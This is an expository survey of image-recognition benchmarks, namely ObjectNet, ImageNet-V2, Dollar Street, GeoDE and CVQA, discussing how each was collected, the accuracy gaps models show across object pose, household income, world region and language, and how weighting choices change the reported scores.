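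ObjectNet's design spreads photographs evenly across rooms, angles and rotations, each considered separately. But four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, and a class has only about 160 photographs, so most combinations are missing from any given class. Workers could also match the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some objects won't stay upside down unless someone holds them.

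Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, dating from 2012 to 2018, on the 18,574 photographs in the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right. In a pilot study, seven people who were asked what objects they could see got about 95% right.

The paper attributes the drop to the controls, citing accuracy differences of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. Those differences are probably inflated. The team ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, and a class has only about 40 photographs per room. With so few, chance alone would put the best of four rooms roughly ten points above the worst. Comparing kitchens with bedrooms over all classes would have avoided the problem.

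A second experiment gives better evidence that the photographs are hard in themselves, not just unfamiliar in style. Barbu and colleagues forbid training on ObjectNet, but made an exception for this experiment. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on 8 photographs per class, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 39%. On 11 other datasets, the same number of examples had typically added about 37 points. Even with 64 photographs per class, accuracy on ObjectNet reached only 50%.

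### Cropping to the object

ObjectNet photographs show rooms as well as objects, and only one of the objects in each is labelled. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that this mixes up two tasks, finding an object and recognising it. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs and ran six networks on only the boxed areas.

Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own results on the whole photographs, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. The gain over the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published was only 10 to 15 points, because Borji's models did worse than theirs on whole photographs. He couldn't find out why, since their code wasn't available. Adding the larger gain to their best result would still leave a gap of at least 15 points with ImageNet, and he concluded that ObjectNet is much harder.

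The boxes give the model help it doesn't normally get, because a person who knows the answer has shown it where to look. They also remove clutter and enlarge small objects, and the experiment can't separate these effects. But when Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet images to the largest labelled object, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points, partly because a whole picture with several objects has several right answers.

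Borji also found photographs of objects that nobody could be expected to identify, such as a spinning fan, and a few with the wrong label. He notes that the surroundings can mislead a model or help it. A model that relies on a nearby monitor to recognise a keyboard will fail on a keyboard by itself, but people use such clues all the time.

### Where models stand now

The gap on ObjectNet has mostly closed for the best models, while the smaller gap on ImageNet-V2 has shrunk less. *DINOv3* compares nine recent image models by training a simple classifier on top of each, using ImageNet's training images. These are the results for six of them.

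| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 54.5% |

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet, 67.0% on ImageNet-V2 and 29% on ObjectNet, which put it 11 points behind PEcore on ImageNet and about 50 behind on ObjectNet. The newer models are better at recognizing objects in odd positions and rooms because of something in their training, perhaps that they saw many more pictures of each object.

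ImageNet-V2 now adds little to what the ImageNet score already shows. The shift of 0.34 calculated from ResNet-152 correctly predicts scores of 81.6% for PEcore and 75.3% for Franca, and its predictions are within about a point for all nine models. ObjectNet adds more, since PEcore and Franca are less than five points apart on ImageNet but nearly 26 apart on ObjectNet. DINOv2 beats Web-DINO on both sets of Flickr photographs but loses to it on ObjectNet, so a developer's choice between those two could depend on which photographs are used.

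General-purpose chatbots do less well than these specialised models on ImageNet's own images. Volkov and colleagues report 72.5% for GPT-5.4 with the original labels and 77.6% with their corrected ones, whereas SigLIP2 scored 86.7% and 89.0%. Part of the remaining difference may arise because the chatbot must choose among 1,000 fixed and sometimes oddly defined names.

### Ordinary photographs or an even spread of poses

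The argument for testing on the kinds of photographs people take is that a score should predict accuracy in use. In real homes, kettles usually stand upright in kitchens, and a model that uses the kitchen to help recognise the kettle is using good evidence. In ObjectNet, an upside-down kettle in a bedroom counts as much as an upright one on a kitchen counter, so the unweighted ObjectNet average doesn't estimate accuracy in everyday use.

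The photographs on Flickr aren't a sample of what people see, and the ImageNet procedure then removed those that too few workers recognised. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, measured the effect of that removal by rebuilding ImageNet from LAION, using only captions to choose the pictures. The photographs in each class were much more varied than in ImageNet, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them. Choosing by eye favours stereotypes, because the person choosing compares each picture with an idea of what the thing should look like.

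ImageNet-V2 is also a poor guide to everyday use, because Recht and colleagues designed it to resemble ImageNet. Its target population is the set of photographs that ImageNet's makers would have accepted. That was the right target for finding out whether researchers had overfitted to the old images. Someone building an app for blind people needs a different target population, since the app's users may photograph things from odd angles, too close or half out of the frame.

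*OOWL500* (2021), which introduced a set of object pictures taken by drone, argues for a return to controlled collection because people don't post pictures with poor lighting, bad focus or an "improper" view. A benchmark that draws only on the web will have too few of these pictures to measure how well models handle them.

Users can also reweight an even spread later, as with the common and rare objects in the first section, because every ObjectNet photograph is labelled with its room, camera angle and rotation. The developer of a household robot could give upright objects most of the weight and still measure how often the model fails on fallen ones. A sample of ordinary photographs might contain only a handful of fallen objects, and usually has no record of which they are.

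This approach works only if somebody knows the weights, and nobody seems to have counted how often household objects lie on their sides. Where people keep things also differs between countries, and four room names can't capture that. Weighting also can't correct for clutter or lighting, because Barbu and colleagues left these to the workers and didn't record them. ObjectNet also leaves out everything too big, too fragile or too dangerous to move, so it has no photographs of beds or fire alarms.

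A developer with access to real users' photographs should probably use a random sample of them for the main score and take extra photographs of the conditions that the sample barely covers. A benchmark maker without such access is better off spreading photographs evenly across poses and rooms, and publishing accuracy for each pose and room. Both should also publish their rule for rejecting photographs and each photograph's selection frequency, so that readers can see whether a model fails on pictures that everybody recognises or only on those that people disagree about.

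## Dollar Street and GeoDE: household objects across incomes and regions

ObjectNet controls the room, camera angle and object pose, but not the household. Dollar Street and GeoDE vary the household deliberately. Dollar Street contains photographs of everyday things such as soap, stoves and beds in homes that range from very poor to very rich. GeoDE contains photographs of 40 kinds of object, commissioned from people in six regions of the world.

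Gapminder, a nonprofit, runs Dollar Street to make "everyday life on different income levels understandable". Photographers visited families at home, and each picture comes with the family's country and monthly consumption in dollars, adjusted for local prices. Web pictures rarely come with either, so researchers adopted the collection to test whether vision models work equally well for everybody.

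### Six recognition systems in 264 homes

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, used a version of Dollar Street with 135 classes from 264 homes in 54 countries. They dropped abstract classes such as "most loved item", leaving 117 classes and 20,455 photographs. They tested the February 2019 versions of five commercial services (from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM) and one network that was trained on public data and scored 78.8% on ImageNet.

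Each service has its own vocabulary, so people, rather than a program, compared the answers with the labels. A judge saw the photograph, the Dollar Street label and the system's five most confident answers, and decided whether any answer matched the label. The system's top-five accuracy is the share of photographs with a match, a more lenient measure than the single-guess accuracy used for ImageNet-V2.

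DeVries and colleagues then sorted the photographs by income into groups of about 2,372 each, so that accuracy could be measured about equally precisely in every group. All six systems showed the same pattern, with accuracy roughly 10 points lower in homes with less than $50 a month than in homes with more than $3,500. (The paper's introduction mistakenly reports a lower error rate for the poorest homes.) Accuracy was also about 15 points higher on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

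All six systems identified soap as food in a photograph from a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month, giving answers that included cheese, bread and spam. For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, most answers related to bathrooms, and IBM's system answered "soap dispenser". The systems did not do especially well on this photograph either, and the judge had to decide whether "bathroom accessory" counted as soap.

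The boundaries between the income groups depend on which homes the photographers visited. Average accuracy over all the photographs therefore doesn't estimate accuracy for the world's households, but comparing the groups doesn't require such an estimate.

### Where the training pictures came from

DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes for the gap, one of which is geography. They mapped the pictures in ImageNet, COCO and Open Images (Google's collection of about nine million Flickr photographs) for which Flickr had a location, and compared the maps with one of world population. All three datasets had far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for their populations.

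The other cause is language. Dataset makers usually start from a list of English nouns and search the web for each, so they miss pictures that people have tagged in other languages. Some garments, festivals and household items have no English name to search for. Even an exact translation can bring up different pictures, as the Hindi words for "wedding" and "spices" do. The paper's example of Inuit languages having over a dozen words for snow is shaky, because the title of the article it cites describes "the genesis and decay of an anthropological example".

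Later evidence supports both causes. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to, for 20 common things such as houses and flags, in three large collections of captioned web images. Among English captions that mentioned a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, African countries for 3.8% and South American ones for 1.8%. A country's share was strongly correlated with its GDP (0.82). In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so the search language considerably affects whose houses end up in the data. The method misses pictures whose captions mention no place, and an American may be less likely to write "in America" under a picture of a house than a tourist is to write "in Kenya".

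The link between these datasets and the 2019 results is still an inference, because five of the six systems were commercial products and DeVries and colleagues couldn't see their training images.

### Labels, judges and a few hundred homes

Some of the gap may come from the test, because Dollar Street often labels objects by their function. Some of its "refrigerators" pictures from poorer homes show pots and pans that the family uses to keep things cool. A model that answers "pot" has recognised the object but will probably be marked wrong.

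Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, estimate that the label doesn't match the object in 38% of cases, averaged over the classes. For example, one photograph labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal, which people in a Malawian home living on $84 a month use to clean their teeth. The estimate is rough because one model captioned each photograph, another picked out the object's name, and a third compared the name with the label, while people corrected only part of the results. If the captioning model misnames things from poor homes more often, some of the mismatches are captioning errors.

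The same team then had CLIP rank all the photographs by how well they fitted a class name, such as "bed", and again by how well they fitted a description of the object's function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". The score was the share of a class's N true pictures that ranked in the top N. Describing the function cut the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. But overall scores fell too, partly because a phrase about cleaning dishes tends to retrieve pictures of dishes. Prompts that gave both the name and the function worked better, with marked gains for the poorer homes and small losses for the richer ones. So part of the gap in the original tests comes from the wording of the labels.

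The judges are another possible source of error, because all of them lived in the United States. DeVries and colleagues looked through examples and thought the effect was very small. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) has better evidence on a slightly different question. Its annotators disputed the label on 2,476 Dollar Street photographs, 18.1% of those they saw. The team showed the disputed photographs to people in several countries. People from the region where a photograph was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere did so 46.8% of the time.

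So where the judge lives seems to matter little. But people, including those from the same part of the world, still rejected about 9% of the labels. Among the disputed pictures, the labels rejected most often were toilet paper (88.4%) and refrigerators (83.5%), both of which a poor household may replace with something else.

Then there is the number of homes. Dividing 20,455 photographs by 264 homes gives about 77 per home. Pictures from one home share its light, its walls and its photographer, so they contain less information than the same number from different homes. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

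1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per home and ρ measures how alike the results within a home are. Nobody has published ρ for this test, but a value of 0.05 would make the 2,372 photographs in an income group worth about 490 independent ones. The chance error in the 10-point gap would then be nearly 3 points, and not the 1.3 points that a plain count of photographs suggests. The gap would survive that comfortably.

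The country figures are much weaker because the 264 homes are spread over 54 countries, an average of about five per country. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues made Dollar Street part of a standard fairness check for vision models in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), using a version with 289 households and about 53 pictures from each. They warn that test sets this small will become unreliable if developers start tuning models to them.

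### Income and region are tangled

Rich and poor homes are spread unevenly across the world, and even more unevenly across Dollar Street. These are the photographs in the version of the dataset that Gustafson and colleagues used.

| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
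| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

More than half of the African pictures come from low-income homes, and none of the European ones do. A model that was right on 60% of low-income pictures, 75% of medium-income ones and 85% of high-income ones in every region would score 67.4% on Africa and 80.0% on Europe, a gap of more than 12 points due entirely to income.

To address this problem, DeVries and colleagues reran their analysis on India alone, the country with the most photographs. Accuracy still rose with income, so they concluded that income and location both play a part. The check is sensible, but the sample is small. If Indian homes had the average number of photographs, the 2,221 Indian photographs would come from fewer than 30 homes. The 200 or so in each income group would come from two or three, so one badly lit home could change the shape of the curve.

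*Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion for rooms. The study had GPT-4V, an early chatbot that accepts images, name the rooms in about 1,200 Dollar Street photographs. Accuracy rose steeply with a country's Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. After adjusting for each family's income, the country's level on the index no longer made a statistically significant difference for GPT-4V, but it still did for six older image networks.

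| Country's development level | Correct | Vague answer | Correct, leaving out vague answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 37% | 68% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% | 85% |
| High | 79% | 15% | 93% |
| Very high | 91% | 5% | 96% |

(The last column is a calculation that assumes no vague answer counted as correct.)

Vague answers such as "room" or "dwelling" account for much of the difference. They are correct but too general, like "flower" for a freesia in WorldVQA. Greene and colleagues suggest that the model may use general words when its confidence is low, or that its developer may have trained it to avoid giving offence. The second explanation is plausible because the older networks' top five answers for somebody's home included a word like "slum", "jail cell" or "junkyard" in 27% of cases. Without the vague answers, the gap between the poorest and richest countries is still 28 points.

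### What makes the pictures from poorer homes harder

Gustafson and colleagues tried to find out what developers should fix when a model fails more often in poor homes. They used about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs whose classes also exist in a large version of ImageNet. To represent a typical picture of each class, they picked three prototypes, the pictures that a standard network had classified correctly with the most confidence. Ten annotators in South-East Asia compared every photograph with its prototypes and ticked whichever of 16 factors set it apart, such as pose, background, colour, texture, lighting or something blocking the view. They ticked an average of 3.2 factors per picture.

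Most factors appeared about equally often at every income level. The exception was texture, which annotators marked in 10.2% of the pictures from low-income homes, 4.2% from medium-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes. Roofs, ceilings, nappies, radios and floors varied most with income, while pens and phones hardly varied. The gap in model accuracy between income levels was about three times as large for the classes that varied most as for those that varied least.

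The model they examined most closely was CLIP, whose top-five accuracy fell by 25.7 points from high-income to low-income homes. To connect factors with mistakes, they calculated for each factor

(share of mistakes with the factor − share of all pictures with the factor) / share of all pictures with the factor.

A value of 1 means that the factor is twice as common among the mistakes as among all the pictures. In low-income homes, texture had the highest value, about 1.7. Blocked views and dark lighting were the other factors most closely linked with the gap. In high-income homes, the most common problem was that the object was small.

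These factors account for less of the gap than the ranking suggests. If 10.2% of low-income pictures have an unusual texture, a ratio of 1.7 puts the share among mistakes at about 28%, so the other 72% of mistakes were on pictures where nobody had marked the texture as unusual. The method also builds in some of the connection it finds. A neural network chose the prototypes, so being unlike the prototype partly means being unlike the pictures a neural network classifies easily.

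Training a network to rely less on texture helped modestly. It correctly classified 29.3% of the pictures from low-income homes that were marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary network, and its overall accuracy was 0.8 points higher. Gustafson and colleagues also found that neither image resolution nor the number of training pictures per class was strongly related to accuracy.

*Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2022) separates two ways in which a class can change from place to place. The first is a change in surroundings. Toothbrushes in the North American and European pictures are mostly in bathrooms, while elsewhere they may lie on a wall or a roof. The second is a change in the mix of objects under one label. "Cleaning equipment" includes brooms, mops and vacuum cleaners, and brooms make up a much larger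 share outside North America and Europe. A model could recognise brooms equally well everywhere and still score lower on "cleaning equipment" in Asia because it recognises vacuum cleaners more accurately. The weighting formula applies here within a single class, and a benchmark that recorded the kind of object could correct for the difference in mix.

One study trained a network on pictures from North America and Europe and another on pictures from Asia, Africa and South America, then tested both on new pictures from the latter three continents. The network trained on local pictures scored 67.7% and the other scored 54.7%. Part of the difference could be because the local network had nearly three times as many pictures to learn from. Methods that adapt a model using unlabelled local pictures recovered at most 4 percentage points.

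### GeoDE: photographs to order from six regions

For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people, recruited through the online-work company Appen, to take 61,940 photographs. They set a quota for each object in each region, so each of the 40 classes has about 260 pictures from each of six regions. No worker contributed a large part of the total, which avoids Dollar Street's problem of having many pictures from each of a few homes.

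GeoDE's classes were chosen because they were likely to look different around the world. Candidates were found by training simple models on GeoYFCC, a set of Flickr pictures selected for geographic diversity. A tag became a candidate if a model handled it badly in a region it hadn't trained on, or if the tag's pictures showed where they were taken. Wild animals that don't live everywhere were removed, and local variants were merged, so that stupas, churches and mosques became "religious building". The final list includes chairs, toothbrushes, stoves, fences and market stalls.

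Neither of the two models they tested had trained on GeoDE. One learned from matching ImageNet classes and the other was CLIP.

| Region | Main countries | ImageNet-trained model | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Italy, Romania, Spain, United Kingdom | 69.9% | 85.8% |
| Americas | Argentina, Colombia, Mexico | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| West Asia | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Turkey | 69.4% | 84.0% |
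| South-East Asia | Indonesia, Philippines, Thailand | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| East Asia | China, Japan, South Korea | 63.3% | 79.9% |
| Africa | Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa | 62.7% | 78.7% |

Both models did best on Europe and worst on Africa, with a gap of about 7 points. The regional gaps for individual objects were far larger. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia, and 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and South-East Asia. With about 260 pictures of each object per region, chance explains only a few points of such gaps. CLIP's worst class overall was "dustbin", at 37.3%, but the list also has a class called "waste container", and confusing the two is an understandable mistake.

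The regional gap is much smaller in GeoDE than in Dollar Street, perhaps partly because of GeoDE's instructions to workers. The object had to fill at least a quarter of the picture, in good light, with nothing in front of it. These rules exclude blocked views and darkness, two of the three factors that Gustafson and colleagues linked with failures in poor homes. GeoDE's contributors also differ from Dollar Street's households. They are Appen workers who need a phone that takes decent pictures, and probably few of them live on less than $50 a month. GeoDE tests how well models recognize the shapes and styles of objects in different regions, while Dollar Street also tests the effect of the conditions in which poor people keep them.

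Ramaswamy and colleagues commissioned photographs for GeoDE because people rarely post pictures of mundane things. The stoves in GeoDE, for example, look used. GeoYFCC was meant to be geographically diverse, but it draws mostly on European countries, and 20 of its 1,197 tags cover 34% of its pictures. The team trained a classifier to distinguish GeoDE pictures from GeoYFCC pictures, and it was 96.3% accurate. A similar classifier was 96.1% accurate at separating GeoDE from Dollar Street, which was not scraped from the web, so any two collection procedures seem to leave a recognisable mark. When the team compared pictures of the same object from the same region, GeoDE did resemble Dollar Street more than it resembled GeoYFCC.

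Choosing only classes that exist everywhere excludes objects found only in some places. Nwatu and colleagues listed the 100 objects that appeared least often in their relabelled Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and looked for each in the class lists of well-known datasets. Open Images, with nearly 20,000 classes, had 61 of them, LVIS 28, ImageNet 8, COCO 2 and GeoDE none. Dollar Street's original labels included only 5, although all 100 objects came from its photographs.

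### Progress on ImageNet and the gap between Europe and Africa

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested whether general progress in models closes these gaps, using 98 models from older networks to large versions of CLIP. For each additional point on ImageNet, models gained 1.18 points on ImageNet-V2 and 1.46 on ObjectNet, but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. On Dollar Street they improved almost twice as fast on European pictures as on African ones, so the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. On GeoDE the regional gap showed no clear trend.

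The tripling is less alarming than it sounds, because very weak models can't have large gaps. In the formula that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet-V2, harder photographs subtract a fixed amount from every model's value inside the brackets. As a hypothetical example, African pictures could subtract 0.5 from every model's value.

| Accuracy on European pictures | Accuracy on African pictures | Gap |
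|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 2.3% | 4.4 points |
| 30.9% | 15.9% | 15.0 points |
| 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 points |
| 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points |
| 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 points |

The disadvantage is the same in every row, but the gap more than quadruples and then shrinks. Most of the models Richards and colleagues tested had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 names, and one standard network got only 23.5% of the Dollar Street pictures right. At that accuracy, a constant disadvantage would produce a gap of around 15 points, and the network's gap was 17.1. So it may be fairer to say that progress on ImageNet left the disadvantage unchanged than that it made things worse.

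The same arithmetic makes another of their results look better. They retrained only the last layer of that network on Dollar Street pictures, and its average accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8% while the gap fell to 5.5 points. A constant disadvantage would have left a gap of about 15 points at that accuracy, so the retraining must have removed most of the disadvantage. Much of the rise in average accuracy probably comes from learning how Dollar Street's labels are used, including which objects are labeled refrigerators. But learning those labels can't explain why the network also improved on GeoDE, where its average accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.0% and its regional gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

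They also tested five popular training methods for making networks more robust. Most narrowed the gap on one dataset and widened it on the other.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of image models from Google DeepMind that developers can build into VLMs to process pictures. A tenth of the training pairs came from web pages in languages other than English, partly to make the models more culturally diverse. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose from 52.1% for an earlier model to 55.2% for its same-sized successor. The gap between income levels hardly changed, at around 28 to 33 points depending on the model.

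*STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how models will perform on unfamiliar data, includes results on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. Stronger models did better for every income group, but the improvement was larger for richer homes. This pattern appeared even though the sample covered only incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, which left out the poorest and richest households.

ImageNet accuracy ranked the models in nearly the same order as Dollar Street accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.90). Richards and colleagues had found much the same, with a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explaining 93% of the variation in Dollar Street scores. Comparing two models by average accuracy would therefore usually favor the same model on either benchmark. But ImageNet accuracy doesn't show how far a model's accuracy falls for particular households.

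No leading chatbot of 2026 seems to have a published score on either dataset, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains for them. Chatbots can explain what they see in a sentence, so a fair test would give them credit for an answer like "a clay pot for keeping food cool". The closest available results are for GPT-4V, which is now several generations old.

### Equal regions, or equal people

GeoDE has the same number of photographs from each region. A benchmark could instead match the distribution of the world's population, or of a particular product's users. The table below gives the average accuracy under each weighting, using the accuracies above and round population figures (in billions, 1.6 for East Asia, 1.5 for Africa, 0.7 each for South-East Asia, Latin America and Europe, and 0.3 for West Asia). The last row is for an invented app with 70% of its users in Europe and 30% in Latin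 America.

| Weights | ImageNet-trained model | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Six regions equally | 66.9% | 82.5% |
| By population | 65.5% | 81.4% |
| By users of the invented app | 69.5% | 85.4% |

Weighting regions by population instead of equally lowers each model's average accuracy by about one point. Reweighting can't change the average by more than the gap between the best and worst regions, which is 7 points here. Weighting by income would matter much more. CLIP's accuracy on Dollar Street is 25.7 points lower for low incomes than for high ones, so moving 30% of the weight from rich homes to poor ones would lower its average by nearly 8 points. GeoDE's makers recorded the workers' gender, age and race, but apparently not their income, so nobody can reweight it by income.

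Weighting regions by population has the advantage of counting each person equally. If regions are weighted equally instead, a person in West Asia counts about five times as much as a person in East Asia, only because of where the makers drew the borders. Splitting Africa in two would double its influence on the score. But with population weights, a model could fail in every small country without visibly changing the total.

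It is better to collect equal numbers of photographs from each region and weight the results by population than to collect in proportion to population. With proportional collection, West Asia would have received about 3,400 of GeoDE's photographs, or 85 per object, and the chance error for one object there would rise from about 2.5 points to more than 4. Equal quotas avoid this, just as an even split did for common and rare objects. Population isn't the only natural standard. Basu and colleagues compared their web collections with the real distribution of some of the objects across countries, and found that on average about a third of countries had fewer pictures than their share. For a test of house recognition, the number of houses may be a better weight than the number of people.

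Weighting a benchmark by a product's current users is right for a company that wants to predict how often the product will fail next month. It is a poor way to judge whether the product is good enough to offer more widely, because people it serves badly have a reason to stop using it. An app that fails on photographs of African kitchens will have few African users, so those failures will barely lower its user-weighted score.

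Richards and colleagues measure the gap in accuracy between the best and worst regions, but that gap also shrinks if a model gets worse on European pictures. This may explain some of the narrowing that Nwatu and colleagues got from describing objects' functions, since overall scores fell. Reporting the accuracy for every region, with the lowest beside the average, avoids the problem.

None of these weights can make up for missing regions. GeoDE's list of main countries omits the United States, Canada and all of South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's people live. The team chose regions that were scarce in public datasets and countries where Appen had enough workers, and the second condition limited the sampling frame. At $1.08 per photograph, excluding the researchers' time, another region of the same size would cost about $11,000.

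## CVQA: pictures and questions chosen by people from thirty countries

GeoDE's fixed list of 40 kinds of object left out anything found in only one place. For *CVQA*, Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) instead asked people to choose pictures relevant to their own country and write questions about them. The resulting dataset has 10,374 multiple-choice questions about 5,239 pictures from 30 countries.

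CVQA divides its questions into 39 strata, each a pair of a country and a language. Spanish in Mexico and Spanish in Spain are separate pairs, and Indonesia has four pairs, for Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Each pair had to contribute at least 200 questions, so the minimum was the same for Chinese in China as for Breton, the only language that represents France.

Each question also belongs to one of ten categories: vehicles, food, people and everyday life, sports, plants and animals, objects and clothing, brands, geography and buildings, traditions and history, and pop culture. The team adapted most of these categories from OK-VQA, an earlier English benchmark, and set no quotas for them.

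### About two people per pair

Romero and colleagues recruited 76 annotators through their own contacts among linguists and language-technology researchers. This gave them about two annotators per country-language pair, and the guidelines allowed at most three. Anyone who supplied at least 100 accepted questions could become a co-author, so the paper has more than seventy authors.

Annotators had to speak the language fluently and know the place well. The team has demographic details for only 36 of them. About 89% of those had lived in the country for more than 16 years, the largest age group was 18 to 30, and about a third were women. Two or three people chose CVQA's pictures and questions for Mongolia, whereas GeoDE had more than 4,500 photographers overall.

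### What the guidelines asked for

Every team worked from the same instructions, written in English. Annotators first found a picture that showed some aspect of the local culture and fitted one of the categories. They were strongly encouraged to use their own photographs, or those of family and friends, because models may have trained on pictures from the web. Otherwise, they could use openly licensed pictures from a short list of sites, including Flickr, Wikimedia Commons and Dollar Street. The picture had to be reasonably sharp, and annotators had to blur private faces, number plates and any text that gave away the answer.

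They then wrote one to three questions that nobody could answer without the picture. In the guidelines' example, a festival in Ecuador, they could ask "In which month is this celebration held?" but could not name the festival, because a model could then answer from memory. Each question also had to have one clear answer. "Where is this monument located?" was not acceptable, since a city, a province and a country would all be correct.

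Each question needed one right answer and three wrong but plausible ones, and had to make sense without the answer choices. This ruled out questions like which song a musician does *not* perform. Annotators wrote everything in the local language and in English. The guidelines encouraged harder questions that involved counting or local common sense, but allowed simple ones about what something is.

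CVQA's instructions also required annotators to avoid stereotypes but did not define the term. Annotators had to find pictures that represented a country without being clichés about it, and had to judge the difference themselves.

Finally, another annotator from the same pair checked every entry and could edit it, comment on it or approve it. The team asked checkers to look for typing errors, wrongly sourced pictures, questions answerable without the picture, and questions with no cultural content. *CulturalBench* (2024), a text-only benchmark, had five people check each question. By its count, CVQA had two, one of whom was the question's author.

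Even one of the guidelines' model examples has a flaw that a checker could miss. It asks what Javanese speakers call a man directing traffic in the road. In the English version, the three wrong options are translated ("grocery man", for instance), but the right one, "Polisi cepek", is not. A model could answer correctly by picking the only untranslated option.

### The 2024 scores

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in the local language |
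|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.6% | 35.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0% | 31.9% |
| CLIP | 42.7% | 30.6% |
| mBLIP (BLOOMZ version) | 39.3% | 32.7% |
| M-CLIP | 38.0% | 33.7% |
| mBLIP (mT0 version) | 31.3% | 30.9% |

Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. If LLaVA guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer, its 49.6% in English would mean that it could answer about a third of the questions, and its 35.5% in the local languages would mean about one in seven.

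Each CVQA question comes in English and the local language with the same picture, so unfamiliar pictures can't explain why LLaVA scored 14 points lower in the local languages. They might explain lower scores on the Chinese questions in WorldVQA. The two closed models' scores hardly changed between languages, and Gemini did slightly better in the local ones.

Romero and colleagues also tested LLaVA without showing it the options, and its accuracy in English fell to 30%. They calculated the probability LLaVA assigned to each of the four answers as a complete phrase and counted the most probable as its choice. Chance was therefore still 25%, only slightly below LLaVA's score. Some of the fall may come from this scoring method, which usually favors short answers over long ones, whatever the picture shows, unless it adjusts for length.

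LLaVA did best on people and everyday life (58.9% in English) and worst on pop culture (44.5%) and food (45.4%). Romero and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains many pictures of everyday human activity, while food and pop culture vary more between countries. This explanation fits food better than pop culture, which was CLIP's third-best category in English and its best in the local languages.

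The type of question could matter as much as the subject. Food questions often ask for the name of a dish, which a model has to have learned, but a model may be able to answer a question about what people are doing just by describing the picture. If Romero and colleagues had reported naming questions separately within each category, readers could tell whether models do worse on foreign food or just on names.

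The source of the picture made little difference to scores. In English, LLaVA scored 48.8% on annotators' own photographs and 49.7% on web pictures. CLIP had the largest gap of the six open models, at 1.9 points, and two of the six did better on the annotators' photographs. So there is little sign that models gained from having seen the web pictures before. Comparing the two sources within each category would be fairer, because annotators' own photographs were most common for food and least common for public figures.

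### Scores since 2024

Researchers still use CVQA. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026), for example, tests a method for multilingual models on its local-language questions. Most published scores are for small open models, and several are no better than LLaVA's from 2024.

*Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained models built on several language models, either in English only or in several languages. On CVQA, the versions built on LLaMA-3.1 8B scored between 47.8% and 49.0%, and those built on the smaller LLaMA-3.2 3B scored between 43.6% and 44.6%. Training in more languages raised scores by two or three points on a test of reading text in pictures but hardly changed them on CVQA.

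Training on cultural facts has helped a little. Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (*Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, 2025) used Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, to generate 22 million questions about people, places, foods and other things from 42 countries. They trained a model called Pangea on a large sample of these questions. Its accuracy at recognising named entities on another benchmark rose by 15.1 points, but its CVQA score rose only from 56.9% to 59.1%. Wikidata may have little on the things CVQA's annotators chose, such as the men who direct traffic for tips.

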